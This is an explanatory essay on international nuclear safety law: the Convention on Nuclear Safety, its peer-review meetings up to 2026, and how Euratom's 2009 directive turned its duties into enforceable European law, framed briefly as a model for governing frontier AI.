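# Safety conventions without enforcement, their conversion into binding regional law, and frontier AI

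## Conventions, standards and directives

International safety law consists of the treaties, standards and regional legislation through which governments try to limit harm from hazardous technologies, at home and across borders. Much of it rests on conventions, which are treaties open to many states. A convention creates legal duties but often has no inspectorate, court or sanctions of its own to enforce them, so a state that falls short faces little more than questions from the other members. Civil nuclear power is one example. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, governments drew up the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996. In 2009 the member states of the European Union wrote most of its duties into European law, under which a court can rule against a government that neglects them. National authorities kept control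 of technical requirements and licensing.

Governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The EU has a binding statute, the AI Act, but most international commitments on these models are promises. Whether the nuclear sequence would suit frontier AI depends on what each kind of legal instrument can do. Calling an instrument "binding" does not make this clear, because people use the word for three different properties.

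### Binding, precise, enforceable

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides a widely used way to distinguish these instruments. It places international arrangements on scales of obligation, precision and delegation, each of which can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for instance, binds its parties and defines the forbidden conduct closely, but gives almost no authority to any outside body.

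Obligation concerns whether states have accepted a rule as law. This depends on their intention, which drafters take care to make clear. The governments that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, specified that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty, which put it outside international law. In principle, a state that breaks a treaty cannot use its domestic law or a change in its preferences as an excuse, and a state injured by the breach can claim reparation or take proportionate countermeasures. If a state breaks a pledge, other governments have only political remedies.

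A precise rule, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour," leaves little room for argument about what it requires, unlike a vague standard such as "do not drive recklessly." Vague standards work well in national legal systems because courts interpret them case by case. Between states there is usually no such court, and Abbott and colleagues point out that the government whose conduct is in question then interprets its own duty. Where a court does exist, vague wording gives power to the judges, as happened with the competition rules in the founding treaty of the European Economic Community. A vague rule can also be stricter than a precise one. A driver who normally does 50 and takes "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less will go slower under that rule than under a limit of 55.

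Delegation covers all the powers that states give third parties to interpret rules, settle disputes, monitor conduct and make further rules. Enforceability, meaning who can compel a state to keep its commitments, is one part of delegation. Abbott and colleagues decline to make it the test of law because hardly any international institution would pass. Enforceability should still be assessed separately for a safety regime, as a comparison of four instruments shows.

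| Instrument | Binding on states? | Precise? | Who can enforce it against a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge (Helsinki Final Act) | No | Moderately | Nobody |
| IAEA safety standards | No | From broad principles to detailed guidance | Nobody, unless the state puts them into its own law |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Yes | Mostly not | Nobody; the parties consult |
| European directive | Yes, as to the result | Varies | The European Commission or another member state, through the EU Court of Justice |

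The safety standards come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna. Madsen, in *Know the IAEA Safety Standards*, describes three tiers: fundamentals that set out principles, requirements that a facility or a regulator must meet, and guides on how to meet them. Countries apply the standards, even the requirements, at their own discretion. The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and when it assists a country. They can still have considerable practical influence elsewhere. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, reports using them as the benchmark when it reviewed its principles for assessing nuclear plants.

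The CNS is nearly the opposite, legally binding but deliberately loose in its wording. The preamble, as printed in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), expressly commits the parties to "fundamental safety principles" rather than detailed standards. Every article from 10 to 19, the technical core of the treaty, requires each party to take "the appropriate steps" without specifying those steps. Article 18 calls for several reliable levels of protection against a release of radioactive material, but gives no number or test. Article 15 mentions dose limits, but each country sets its own. The treaty has no provision for verification, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes in its profile, and *EU Law on Nuclear Safety* (Stanič, 2010) finds no mechanism for enforcement or sanctions.

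Abbott and colleagues classify the Vienna ozone convention of 1985 as binding, imprecise and without independent authority behind it. They do not classify the CNS, but it is a similar treaty. In 1987, states hardened the ozone regime through the Montreal Protocol, which set out precise, elaborate rules but still delegated little authority. Europe's 2009 nuclear safety directive instead kept much of the CNS's general language, but a court could enforce the directive's obligations.

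### How European law reaches a member state

Nuclear safety directives come from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, created by a 1957 treaty. Euratom remains legally separate from the EU but has the same members and is run by the EU institutions. It has itself been a party to the CNS since January 2000, under a clause that lets regional organisations join.

EU legislators can pass two main forms of general law, regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state without national legislation, so a company can read its duties in the European text. A directive binds national governments to a result and a deadline but, according to the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, leaves them the choice of form and methods. A reactor operator therefore has no duties under a directive until its own country has legislated.

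That national step is called transposition. According to EUR-Lex's *Transposition*, each government must adopt the necessary laws by the deadline and report them to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which checks whether they meet the directive's aims. States generally get about two years; for the 2009 nuclear directive they had until July 2011. If a country does nothing, the Commission can start an infringement procedure, the process by which it takes a member state to the Court of Justice. It can also do so if a country transposes a directive badly, for example by copying the words without giving its regulator the powers needed to carry them out.

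Directives also differ in how far they let national laws diverge. Under minimum harmonisation, a state's rules may be stricter than the European text but not laxer. If such a directive required a safety review of each plant every ten years, a government could require one every five, but not every fifteen. Maximum harmonisation would fix the interval at ten for everyone. The nuclear directive is of the minimum kind. Its preamble, as published on EUR-Lex, bases the principle on the Court's case law, under which uniform standards for protecting workers and the public do not stop a state from going further. This makes a common law easier for cautious countries to accept, since they can keep any stricter rules they already have, but it also means that rules still differ between countries.

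### From a convention to an operator's licence

The instruments form a chain of five: a general duty in a convention, peer review, a regional directive, national law, and a condition in an operator's licence. Following one duty from the convention to the licence is the easiest way to see who can compel whom.

Article 14 of the CNS obliges each contracting party (a state or regional organisation that has joined) to ensure "comprehensive and systematic safety assessments" of its nuclear plants before construction and throughout their lives. Each party owes this duty to the others, but the convention gives nobody the power to compel performance. If two parties disagree about what the duty means, Article 29 provides only that they consult at a meeting.

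Before each review meeting, the state must report on how it has carried out its duties. Experts from the other countries then study the report and ask questions, a process known as peer review. Other governments can embarrass a state whose answers are weak and can recommend improvements, but they cannot require them.

The directive is the first of these instruments that can be enforced against states. European law requires governments to make licence holders regularly assess and improve the safety of their installations. Stanič explains that, under Articles 141 to 143 of the Euratom Treaty, the Commission or another member state can sue a government that fails to do so. A government that then ignores the judgment risks fines. These measures apply only to states. The directive gives the Commission no right to inspect power stations unannounced, and national regulators are still responsible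 for checking the plants.

National law extends the duty from the government to the operating company. Once parliament or a ministry has enacted it, the company must comply, and the national regulator and the courts can enforce it. The regulator then applies the duty to a specific site through the licence, for example by requiring the company to submit a new analysis of flood risk by a certain date. If the company does not comply, the regulator can change, suspend or withdraw the licence.

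The links are not in chronological order. Article 7 of the CNS already requires every party to have national safety rules, a licensing system, inspections and the power to revoke a licence. So well before 2009, European reactor operators answered to a regulator that could shut them down. But no outside body could make a state keep its rules adequate or its regulator competent and independent. The directive addressed that gap and left the relation between regulator and operator largely unchanged.

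### Why states join treaties that nobody can enforce

Sovereignty is the most obvious reason. The preamble of the CNS reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant, and few governments would let outsiders decide whether to close a station on which their electricity supply depends. Article 6, the strictest passage of the treaty, calls for the shutdown of old plants that their owners cannot bring up to standard. Even there, the timing may take account of "the whole energy context" and of the social and economic impact. Abbott and colleagues find that weak forms of law are typical of fields where states contest the norms and guard their autonomy.

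Light duties also encourage wide membership. This matters more in nuclear safety than in most fields because the countries whose plants most worry their neighbours may be the least willing to submit to a court. The drafters wanted the reactor states in from the start, so they required 22 ratifications before the treaty could enter into force, including seventeen from states with a reactor that had already run. By 2005, according to NTI, every country with an operating nuclear power plant belonged. Iran later became an exception when its Bushehr plant started up, and in 2013 it was the only one. The treaty had 95 contracting parties by April 2024, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). This does not prove that a court would have kept countries away, but it seems unlikely that all the same countries would have joined a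 treaty with one.

A regulator will also be less candid about a weakness in front of foreign colleagues if one of them can use the admission in a lawsuit. Article 27 keeps the debates at review meetings confidential to allow "open and frank discussions" based on mutual trust, according to the IAEA's booklet. IAEA lecture slides describe the convention as a whole as relying on the parties' common interest in higher safety, not on "control and sanction".

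This design reflects a general theory of compliance that the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes developed in the early 1990s. They held that states mostly keep their treaties, and that failures usually result from ambiguous text, limited administrative capacity, or changed economic and social conditions, and seldom from defiance. Punishment does little to fix these problems, but technical help, clearer dispute procedures and more openness may do a lot. An episode from the CNS fits the theory. According to NTI, six parties (Bangladesh, Lebanon, Mali, Moldova, Singapore and Sri Lanka) neither submitted their required report nor attended the review meeting in 2002. None of them ran a nuclear power plant, and lack of staff or interest is a likelier explanation than defiance.

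The standard objection comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accept that states mostly comply with treaties but deny that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary, because governments tend to sign treaties they can keep. They compare this to a school board that cuts orchestra rehearsals, finds that the players make no more wrong notes than before, and concludes that rehearsals were a waste of money, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music. To learn anything from a compliance record, one has to know what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

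They support the point with a model of two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without an agreement. Either can gain by cheating while the other complies, and the only deterrent is that the victim will raise its own tariff for a time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 per cent holds if each side expects cheating to bring two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how much governments value the future, but the general result is that deeper agreements need stronger punishments.

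It is uncertain how much of this applies to the CNS. Stanič expected the directive to require no significant changes in the law of countries with nuclear installations, because their arrangements already met most of the requirements of both the directive and the convention. This would fit a convention that required little beyond what states would have done anyway, but it would equally fit one that had led them to improve safety over the preceding decade. Downs and colleagues call for a comparison with a world in which the treaty did not exist, which nobody can observe. Nuclear safety also differs from tariffs because a government that neglects a reactor endangers its own population first, so it has less to gain from cheating than a government that protects its industries at a neighbour's expense. The objection should be strongest where a safety measure is expensive and much of the benefit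 falls abroad, as may happen when owners of old plants would have to rebuild them to a modern standard.

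## How peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety works

The CNS's review meetings largely determine whether it makes governments do more than they otherwise would, because the parties have no other regular way to influence one another. The parties meet in Vienna, normally every three years, and work from written reports without inspecting any reactor.

### Why governments wrote an "incentive" convention

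Within months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments concluded two treaties on responding to reactor accidents, one on notifying other countries quickly and one on helping the affected country. Neither covered how a country builds, runs and supervises its plants. The preamble of the CNS, as published by the IAEA, lists both treaties and recognises that an accident can have effects across borders, so neighbouring countries also have an interest in preventing one.

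A treaty on prevention took longer. According to the IAEA record of the 1994 diplomatic conference, a group of experts held seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994 to prepare a draft. The conference then adopted the text in four days. Its fifteen-member drafting committee included Russia and Ukraine, which now dispute control of one of the plants the treaty covers. The experts took many of the treaty's duties from safety principles the IAEA published in 1993, so most regulators probably found little new in the text.

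The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention" without defining the term. The incentives come from the peer review. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) call for each government to write its report as a self-assessment. An official who has to describe the national system article by article is likely to notice gaps in it, and the government has a reason to close some of them before foreign experts read the report. Countries can also copy one another's solutions, and the guidelines treat this kind of learning as a main purpose of the review.

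### What the convention asks of a state

Many of the duties concern institutions rather than equipment. Article 7 requires a national framework of rules, licences, inspections and enforcement. Article 8 requires a regulatory body with the authority, competence, money and staff to apply that framework. It also requires "effective separation" between the regulator and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. A ministry whose job is to expand nuclear power has a reason to overlook problems that would delay the expansion, and separation protects the regulator from that pressure.

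Article 9 places prime responsibility for safety on the licence holder, usually the company that runs the plant. The regulator supervises the company but does not take over its responsibility. Besides the safety assessments already described, Article 14 requires continuing tests and inspections to confirm that a plant still matches its design and stays within its operating limits. Article 16 requires countries to have emergency plans for on and off the site and to test them routinely. A government must also give nearby states the information they need for their own plans. Countries without reactors must also prepare if an accident in a neighbouring country could affect them.

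Words such as "adequate" and "effective" recur in these articles, and nobody can measure whether a regulator has adequate staff. This is a good reason to ask other regulators, who know from experience how many inspectors a given number of reactors needs.

The treaty covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants and the fuel and waste facilities on the same sites. It leaves out military reactors, research reactors and floating power stations. New designs fit this definition less well, and in April 2026 the parties agreed to consider how to discuss which types of reactor it should include.

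### One review cycle, from September 2024 to April 2026

The most recent cycle began with an organisational meeting on 5 September 2024, nineteen months before the review meeting. The parties divided themselves into seven country groups of about fourteen members each. Each group includes countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none, regardless of geography. Under the current rules, set out in the IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), the parties draw lots within each category and draw again if three of the seven largest programmes land in the same group.

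Each group has a chair, a vice-chair, a coordinator who sorts the incoming questions, and a rapporteur who drafts the findings. None of them may serve in a group that includes their own country.

National reports were due on 1 September 2025. The regulator normally writes the report, with help from the operating companies, and explains what the country has done under each article of the convention. It must also describe progress on earlier findings, including those from other international reviews such as IRRS missions. In these missions, an IAEA-led team compares a country's regulatory system with the agency's standards. A country that has no nuclear plants and plans none may report only on its emergency preparations.

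Any party could then send written questions to any other party, in any group, through a secure website until 15 December. Answers were due by 16 March 2026. Meanwhile, the coordinators looked for common themes in the questions, and the rapporteurs drafted findings on each country. The guidelines call for these drafts two weeks before the meeting in Vienna, so a government knows in advance roughly what its peers are likely to conclude.

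The review meeting ran from 13 to 24 April. After a short opening session, the country groups met on five days. In each group, each country in turn presented its report, answered the written questions and took more from the floor. Parties from other groups could join the discussion of a report if they had sent questions about it. Otherwise they could only listen. The group then had to agree by consensus on a country review report. Since the country under review is a full member of its group, it can apparently block a finding about itself.

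In the second week, the rapporteurs presented the findings to all the parties, and each country could reply. Journalists may not attend this part. The parties then adopted a public summary report, again by consensus. Under the guidelines, this report should list the countries that submitted national reports but should not name the country behind any particular safety concern. The president of the meeting can add a separate account with personal views, as Jammal (2017) did in *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* after chairing the seventh meeting.

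The parties will next meet in April 2029. By then each country has to report what it has done about the challenges and suggestions it received, and its new group must document the progress. If there has been none, the group can do little more than record that and raise the issue again. The treaty allows at most three years between review meetings, but the parties did not hold the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic, so six years passed between the 2017 and 2023 meetings.

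### The four kinds of finding

Country groups sort their conclusions into four categories, two favourable and two critical. A good practice is a new or revised way of working that contributes significantly to safety, that at least one country has tried successfully, and that others could adopt but mostly have not. An area of good performance is a significant achievement for the country concerned, even if other countries have already done the same. For example, if a regulator devised a better way of testing flood defences, its country's group might record a good practice, while a country that introduced the same test later could expect only an area of good performance.

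A challenge is either a difficult task beyond a country's day-to-day work or a weakness it needs to remedy. Replacing a generation of inspectors who are about to retire would count, even if nobody had done anything wrong. A suggestion is an action the country needs to take to carry out its obligations better. A suggestion is the closest a country group comes to telling a government that it has fallen short, but none of the four categories amounts to a finding that a state has broken the treaty.

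The double meaning of "challenge" makes the totals hard to interpret. A country with ten challenges may have a badly run regulator, or it may be building several reactors at once and have described the difficulties honestly. The guidelines note that the country under review has often already identified its challenges itself.

### Participation in 2026 and earlier

The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) gives detailed figures for the April meeting, and its *Summary Report* (2023) gives corresponding figures for the previous meeting. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Strengthening the 7th Review Meeting* (2017) gives only attendance and report figures, so the other cells in the 2017 column are blank.

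| | 2017 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting parties | 80 | 91 | 98 |
| Attended | 77 (96%) | 81 (89%) | 87 (89%) |
| Sent no national report | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Sent the report late | | 9 | 11 |
| Asked no written question | | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions submitted | | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Questions never answered | | 72 | 79 |
| Reports public on the IAEA site at the time of the meeting | | 12 | 12 |
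| Good practices | | 15 | 22 |
| Areas of good performance | | 241 | 207 |
| Challenges | | 201 | 164 |
| Suggestions | | 61 | 57 |

The meetings have grown, but participation has not improved. Seven countries joined between the 2023 and 2026 meetings, yet 74 parties sent their reports on time for each. The 2020 meeting was cancelled, but the parties had already completed the written stage, so that cycle can be compared too. The number of parties that sent no report rose from one before the 2020 cycle to four in that cycle, eight in 2023 and thirteen in 2026. The number that asked no questions rose from 24 in the 2020 cycle to 30 in 2023 and 33 in 2026, although it has stayed at about a third of the membership since 2023.

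Attendance also overstates how many countries went through a review. Of the 87 parties present in 2026, 79 gave their national presentation.

New members account for little of this, since Liberia was the only one of the seven that joined after 2023 to stay away in 2026. Most of the absentees had been absent before. Ten parties missed the 2023 meeting, and the summary report named them. Eight of them missed the 2026 meeting too, and the other two, Albania and Angola, attended without presenting anything. Of the eight parties that sent no report in 2023, five sent none in 2026, Bahrain and Nigeria sent theirs late, and only Morocco reported on time. Public naming, the mildest sanction available, seems to have had little effect on these governments.

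The consequences for reactor safety are smaller than the totals suggest. None of the thirteen countries without a report has a nuclear power plant. Among the parties that operate one, China submitted its report late, and Mexico was the only one that asked no questions. The other parties lose little when Mali or Benin is absent from a discussion of reactor ageing. They mainly miss learning how such countries would cope with an accident across the border.

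Bangladesh is a more serious case, since it is building its first nuclear plant and a new operator has the most to learn from its peers. It did not attend its country group's sessions in 2023, and in 2026 it was one of three parties, with Lebanon and Tunisia, that did not answer the written questions they received. Iran is still not a party to the convention.

In 2026 the parties acknowledged that many of them had only partly met their review obligations. They agreed that this "limits the effectiveness of the peer review process" and noted that the presidents of the previous two meetings had reported a similar problem.

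### How much pressure peers can exert

The clearest example of peer pressure is the effort to raise participation in the 2017 meeting. Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Canada's nuclear regulator, presided over the meeting and led the effort. According to the commission, he and his colleagues spent 18 months writing to the parties, with separate letters to those that had failed to meet their obligations in the past. Canada also approached governments through diplomatic channels in Ottawa and Vienna. All but one of the 80 parties sent a report, and all but three attended.

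This is the commission's account of work led by one of its own officials, and it does not show what would have happened without the letters. But the decline since then suggests that the effort mattered, and that the pressure came from one energetic president with a government's support rather than automatically from the convention.

It is also far easier to persuade a ministry to send in a document than to spend money on a reactor or give up control of a regulator. Most of the favourable evidence on these larger changes comes from the participants. The IAEA booklet on the convention states that the meetings in the first decade concentrated on specific technical problems, and that countries showed they had made or were making improvements. An earlier summary report of the convention recorded "a high degree of compliance," but the parties had reported that compliance themselves. Downs and colleagues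 argued that, for treaties in general, a good compliance record reveals little unless one knows what states would have done without the treaty.

In Japan, however, peer review did not bring about one of the few institutional changes that the treaty plainly calls for, even though the country was wealthy and had a large nuclear programme and ample expertise. Japan had been a party since the convention entered into force, and had been through four review meetings by the time of the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011. Yet its nuclear regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement that is hard to reconcile with Article 8. In 2012 the parties held an extraordinary meeting on the lessons of the accident, but a Swiss proposal to strengthen the treaty itself failed in 2015.

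Some of the weakness comes from the way the country groups work. In 2023 delegates repeatedly noted that different groups were inconsistent in awarding challenges, suggestions and good practices. The parties then introduced checklists to make the judgments more uniform, but in 2026 they again noted different methods and results. Two countries with the same fault may receive different findings because the draw put them in different groups. A minister who wants to dismiss an unwelcome finding can point to a country that had the same fault but did not receive the finding. Because of this inconsistency, the fall in challenges from 201 to 164 is also not good evidence that plants became safer.

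Anonymity reduces the pressure further. Voters and journalists can learn from the summary report that Libya sent no report, but not which country has too few inspectors. The national reports fill part of the gap. Since 2017 the IAEA has published each one within 90 days of the meeting unless the country objects, and World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* reported that all the parties had made theirs public for the first time. But governments write these reports about themselves, and the country review reports, which contain their peers' judgment, remain on the secure website.

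Peer pressure under the CNS therefore works mostly on regulators who already care what their foreign colleagues think. A finding from abroad may help them argue for staff or money at home. Peer pressure has much less effect on a government that does not attend the review meetings, or on a ministry that would rather accept a finding against it than give up control.

### The Zaporizhzhia plant

In March 2022, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, which has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. The convention assigns each state duties for the plants under its jurisdiction, on the assumption that the state can license the operator, send in inspectors and order a shutdown. Ukraine claims the legal authority to do this at Zaporizhzhia but cannot exercise it. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says the Russian presence prevents Ukraine's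 authorities from carrying out their responsibilities under the convention, and rejects Russia's claims about the plant.

The summary reports cover this only briefly. The 2023 report recorded that one party could only partially fulfil its commitments because of an armed conflict in the country. The 2026 report recorded that one party had lost control of an installation. Neither passage names Ukraine or Russia. A footnote in the 2026 report identifies the plant by its initials and notes that some parties made "disagreeing statements," which appear in the president's separate report.

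The consensus rule explains much of this reticence, because Russia is a party and can withhold its agreement. In 2023, many governments recorded their objections in documents outside the review. In the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the signatories regretted that the summary report did not accurately reflect the discussions. Forty-one of the 91 parties signed another joint statement, the UK government's *Ukraine* (2023), which condemned Russia's actions against nuclear safety.

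Consultation under Article 29 may help two regulators who interpret a phrase differently, but it cannot decide which state is responsible for an occupied plant. At the 2026 meeting, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, asked delegates to take geopolitical disputes to other forums and concentrate on technical matters. His advice may have protected the review of the other parties' plants, but the war caused the main technical problem at Zaporizhzhia, which is that the regulator has no access or authority.

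A court could have ruled on Ukraine's rights, but its judgment would not have removed the troops, so it would be unfair to treat this as a test of peer review alone. Some parties have strengthened their own emergency preparations or given material and financial support to the affected plants. But the review could not produce an agreed public statement of who was preventing the regulator from doing its job, a much smaller task than ending the occupation.

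### The case for leaving sanctions out

Defenders of the convention reply that sanctions would make countries less candid in the review. A regulator who admits to a shortage of inspectors may get useful advice from someone who has solved the same problem. If the admission could lead to a fine, government lawyers would go through the report first and might describe the shortage as a "staffing transition". The other parties would then know less about the country than they do now, and its own officials would have less reason to look for faults.

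The parties take this argument seriously enough to accept some drawbacks. In 2023 they considered letting delegates follow certain country group sessions by video, which might have helped small countries that cannot afford to send a team to Vienna for two weeks. An IAEA study had found this technically feasible but identified a risk to confidentiality, and the parties kept the sessions closed to outside connections.

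Some evidence suggests that the discussions are candid. The summary reports of 2023 and 2026 both describe a lively and frank exchange of views, and governments often name their own challenges before anyone else does. But these descriptions come from the delegates themselves, and outsiders cannot check them because the debates are secret. The absence of penalties also does not guarantee frank answers. The 2023 report noted that some replies to written questions had no technical substance, and the parties had to remind one another that such replies undermine the review.

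Confidentiality and freedom from sanctions are also separate protections, although defenders tend to treat them as one. The parties have already given up some confidentiality by publishing national reports, and the number of written questions still rose from 2023 to 2026. That number is a poor measure of candour, but there is no sign that openness has stopped governments from asking questions. Sanctions may well harm candour more than openness does, since a fine gives a government a stronger motive to hide a fault than a critical newspaper article does.

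The argument that penalties would discourage states from admitting problems is weakest for states that do not take part at all, since a country that sends no report has admitted nothing. But a penalty for not reporting might drive some small members out of the treaty, and it would do little to help a ministry that has nobody qualified to write a report. In 2026 the parties instead asked the IAEA to continue its training for governments before the 2029 meeting.

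## How the convention's duties became European law in 2009

Euratom existed for half a century before it had a law on reactor safety. Its founding treaty did not clearly give it the power to make one, and several governments with nuclear plants did not want it to have that power. A 2002 court judgment settled most of the question of whether it did. Political agreement took almost seven more years, and came only after national regulators set out the terms on which they could accept a European law.

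### A treaty on health protection

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 has a chapter on health and safety but none on nuclear power plants. Article 2(b) requires Euratom to establish uniform safety standards to protect the health of workers and the public. Article 30 defines the "basic standards" it can set: maximum doses of radiation, maximum levels of exposure and contamination, and principles for monitoring workers' health. Article 32 allows Euratom's institutions to revise or supplement these standards.

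For decades, most people read these articles narrowly. According to Stanič, the accepted view until 2002 was that Article 30 covered only radiation protection and waste. Radiation protection limits how much radiation reaches people, while nuclear safety concerns the defences inside a plant that stop radioactive material from escaping. On the narrow reading, Euratom could legislate on a maintenance worker's annual dose but not on a plant's backup cooling pumps. The Council of the European Union, in which the member states' ministers vote, went no further on reactor safety than two resolutions, in 1975 and 1992, which encouraged countries to bring their requirements closer together.

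Euratom's accession to the CNS turned this into an open dispute. A regional organisation that joins the convention must declare which articles apply to it and the extent of its powers. In September 1994 the Commission proposed a broad declaration that covered legislation, safety assessment, emergency planning, siting, design and operation. The Council approved the accession in December 1998, but with a declaration that Euratom had powers only under Article 15, on radiation doses, and Article 16(2), on giving the population and neighbouring states information for emergencies. The Commission sued the Council two months later. While the case was pending, the convention took effect for Euratom on 30 April 2000 with the narrow declaration attached.

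### The Court's reasoning in Case C-29/99

In *Commission v Council* (Case C-29/99, 2002), before the European Court of Justice, the two sides agreed on a good deal. The Commission accepted that the Euratom Treaty gave Euratom no power to regulate the opening and operation of nuclear plants, but argued that the risk from operating them was still Euratom's concern. The Council replied that the member states had kept power over the plants, so Euratom's role was limited to protecting the public. It also objected that the Commission really wanted an advisory opinion on the extent of Euratom's powers, which the treaty does not provide for. The Court rejected this objection and ruled on the substance.

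The Court first reasoned that the declaration had to be complete, because the other parties to the convention need to know whether Euratom or its member states will carry out a given duty. If the Council had left out any power that Euratom held, it had broken European law, so the Court had to establish what those powers were.

The Court then interpreted the health chapter in light of its purpose. The preamble of the Euratom Treaty refers to conditions of safety that will eliminate hazards to life and health, and the Court reasoned that nobody can protect people from harmful radiation without controlling its sources. It had already interpreted the chapter broadly in a 1988 case about the Cattenom power station in France, when it rejected the argument that a government could authorise the disposal of radioactive waste first and inform the Commission afterwards. The Court concluded that it should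 not draw "an artificial distinction" between protecting public health and the safety of radiation sources.

The Court then went through the disputed articles of the convention one by one to determine how much power Euratom had in each field, and found that its powers were much stronger in some fields than in others.

| Article of the CNS | Power that the Court found | Basis in the Euratom Treaty |
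|---|---|---|
| 7, legislation and licensing | To legislate for an authorisation system that member states must apply | Articles 30 to 32 |
| 14, assessment and verification | To recommend how states harmonise safety assessments, and to check their monitoring of radioactivity | Articles 33 and 35 |
| 16(1) and (3), emergency plans | To set basic standards, including a duty on states to draw up plans | Articles 30 and 32 |
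| 17, siting | To examine plans for waste disposal that could contaminate another member state | Article 37 |
| 18 and 19, design, construction and operation | To recommend how states harmonise their rules | Article 33 |

The Council was right to leave out Articles 1 to 5, because they create no separate duties for a declaration of powers to cover. The Court annulled the declaration only to the extent that it omitted the articles in the table.

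The ruling on Article 7 made a directive possible. Euratom cannot authorise the construction or operation of a reactor, but it can require every member state to have an authorisation system and can legislate on what that system must include. For design and operation, the Court pointed only to a power to make non-binding recommendations. It neither confirmed nor ruled out a stronger power. A directive about institutions therefore had a firmer legal basis than one setting engineering rules would have had.

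The Court annulled only part of a declaration and Euratom remained a party, so Nuclear Engineering International's *Euratom legislation redrafted* overstated the effect when it reported that the Council's mistake had made the ratification "null and void". The Commission drew up a new version for ministers to approve, and in April 2004 it amended its *Commission Decision of 16 November 1999* (1999), under which Euratom had joined. The treaty itself stayed the same. As *Nuclear Safety and Security in Europe* points out, Euratom's role in this field developed through the Court's case law and had no legal basis of its own in the treaty.

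### The proposals that failed

On 30 January 2003, seven weeks after the judgment, the Commission proposed two directives, one on the safety of nuclear installations and one on spent fuel and radioactive waste. It already had the opinion of the expert group that the treaty requires it to consult, so it must have started work before the Court ruled.

One reason for the hurry was that ten countries, several with Soviet-designed reactors, were due to join the EU in May 2004. During accession negotiations, the EU had asked Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close a total of eight older reactors, although it had no common safety standard of its own.

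Austria, a member state without nuclear power, objected from 1998 onwards to the start-up of the Temelín plant in the Czech Republic. The Commission mediated, and a 2001 agreement gave Austria a "watching brief" over the plant's safety. Stanič quotes the Commission's view that common standards would have made the matter much simpler, because the Commission could then have routinely checked whether the Czech Republic had adopted them.

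The Council had no majority for or against the two proposals. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008) attributes the deadlock to a blocking minority of governments that considered the binding rules too detailed and doubted that the proposal respected subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. According to Stanič, the opponents included Britain and Germany, which feared that their national regulators would lose power in a strategically important industry. The Commission revised the text in 2004, again without success, and in June of that year ministers settled for a set of conclusions and a consultation. About 70 experts from the member states and the Commission took part in the working party that followed, which reported at the end of 2006.

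Governments that cared about safety could still hold this position. A regulator with long-established methods stood to lose from a detailed European code, even a strict one. It would have had to rewrite its requirements, and might have had to defend to the Commission decisions it used to make alone.

Meanwhile, the regulators were harmonising their rules without a directive. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), a group of chief regulators from 17 countries, compared national requirements with the IAEA safety standards. In January 2006 it published common "reference levels" for power reactors, and its members aimed to bring their national requirements into line by 2010. Opponents of a directive could take this as proof that Europe did not need one, but it also made a directive easier to write, because the technical detail that had caused so much trouble in 2003 could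 now be left to the reference levels.

### The ten principles

In July 2007 the Commission created a high-level group that became known as the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG). It consists of the heads and senior staff of the regulators of all the member states, including those without nuclear power, and a senior official from the Commission. According to Stanič, its members were "highly divided" over whether Europe needed a binding law at all. They agreed to analyse the advantages and drawbacks before anyone proposed one, and to use ten principles as the test. In paraphrase, a European measure should:

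1. improve safety and its regulation continuously, and add something of value;
2. let each state impose stricter requirements than the common ones;
3. be flexible, and leave each state's regulatory approach fundamentally unchanged;
4. strengthen the national regulator and take nothing away from it;
5. give the Commission no larger part in regulatory decisions, and bring in no other bodies;
6. draw no resources away from national regulation or international cooperation;
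7. comply with the Convention on Nuclear Safety;
8. avoid discrimination between states that use nuclear power and states that do not;
9. make nuclear safety and its regulation more transparent;
10. be clear about who is responsible for what.

Principles 2 to 6 left control with individual countries. Principle 3 ruled out a common technical code by letting each country keep its own approach, whether its regulator set broad goals for operators or prescribed particular equipment. Under principle 4, any new power over operators had to go to the national regulator. Principle 5 excluded a European inspectorate and any right for the Commission to review a licence. Principle 6 allowed regulators to object even to extra paperwork, and the directive later timed its reports to fit the CNS cycle.

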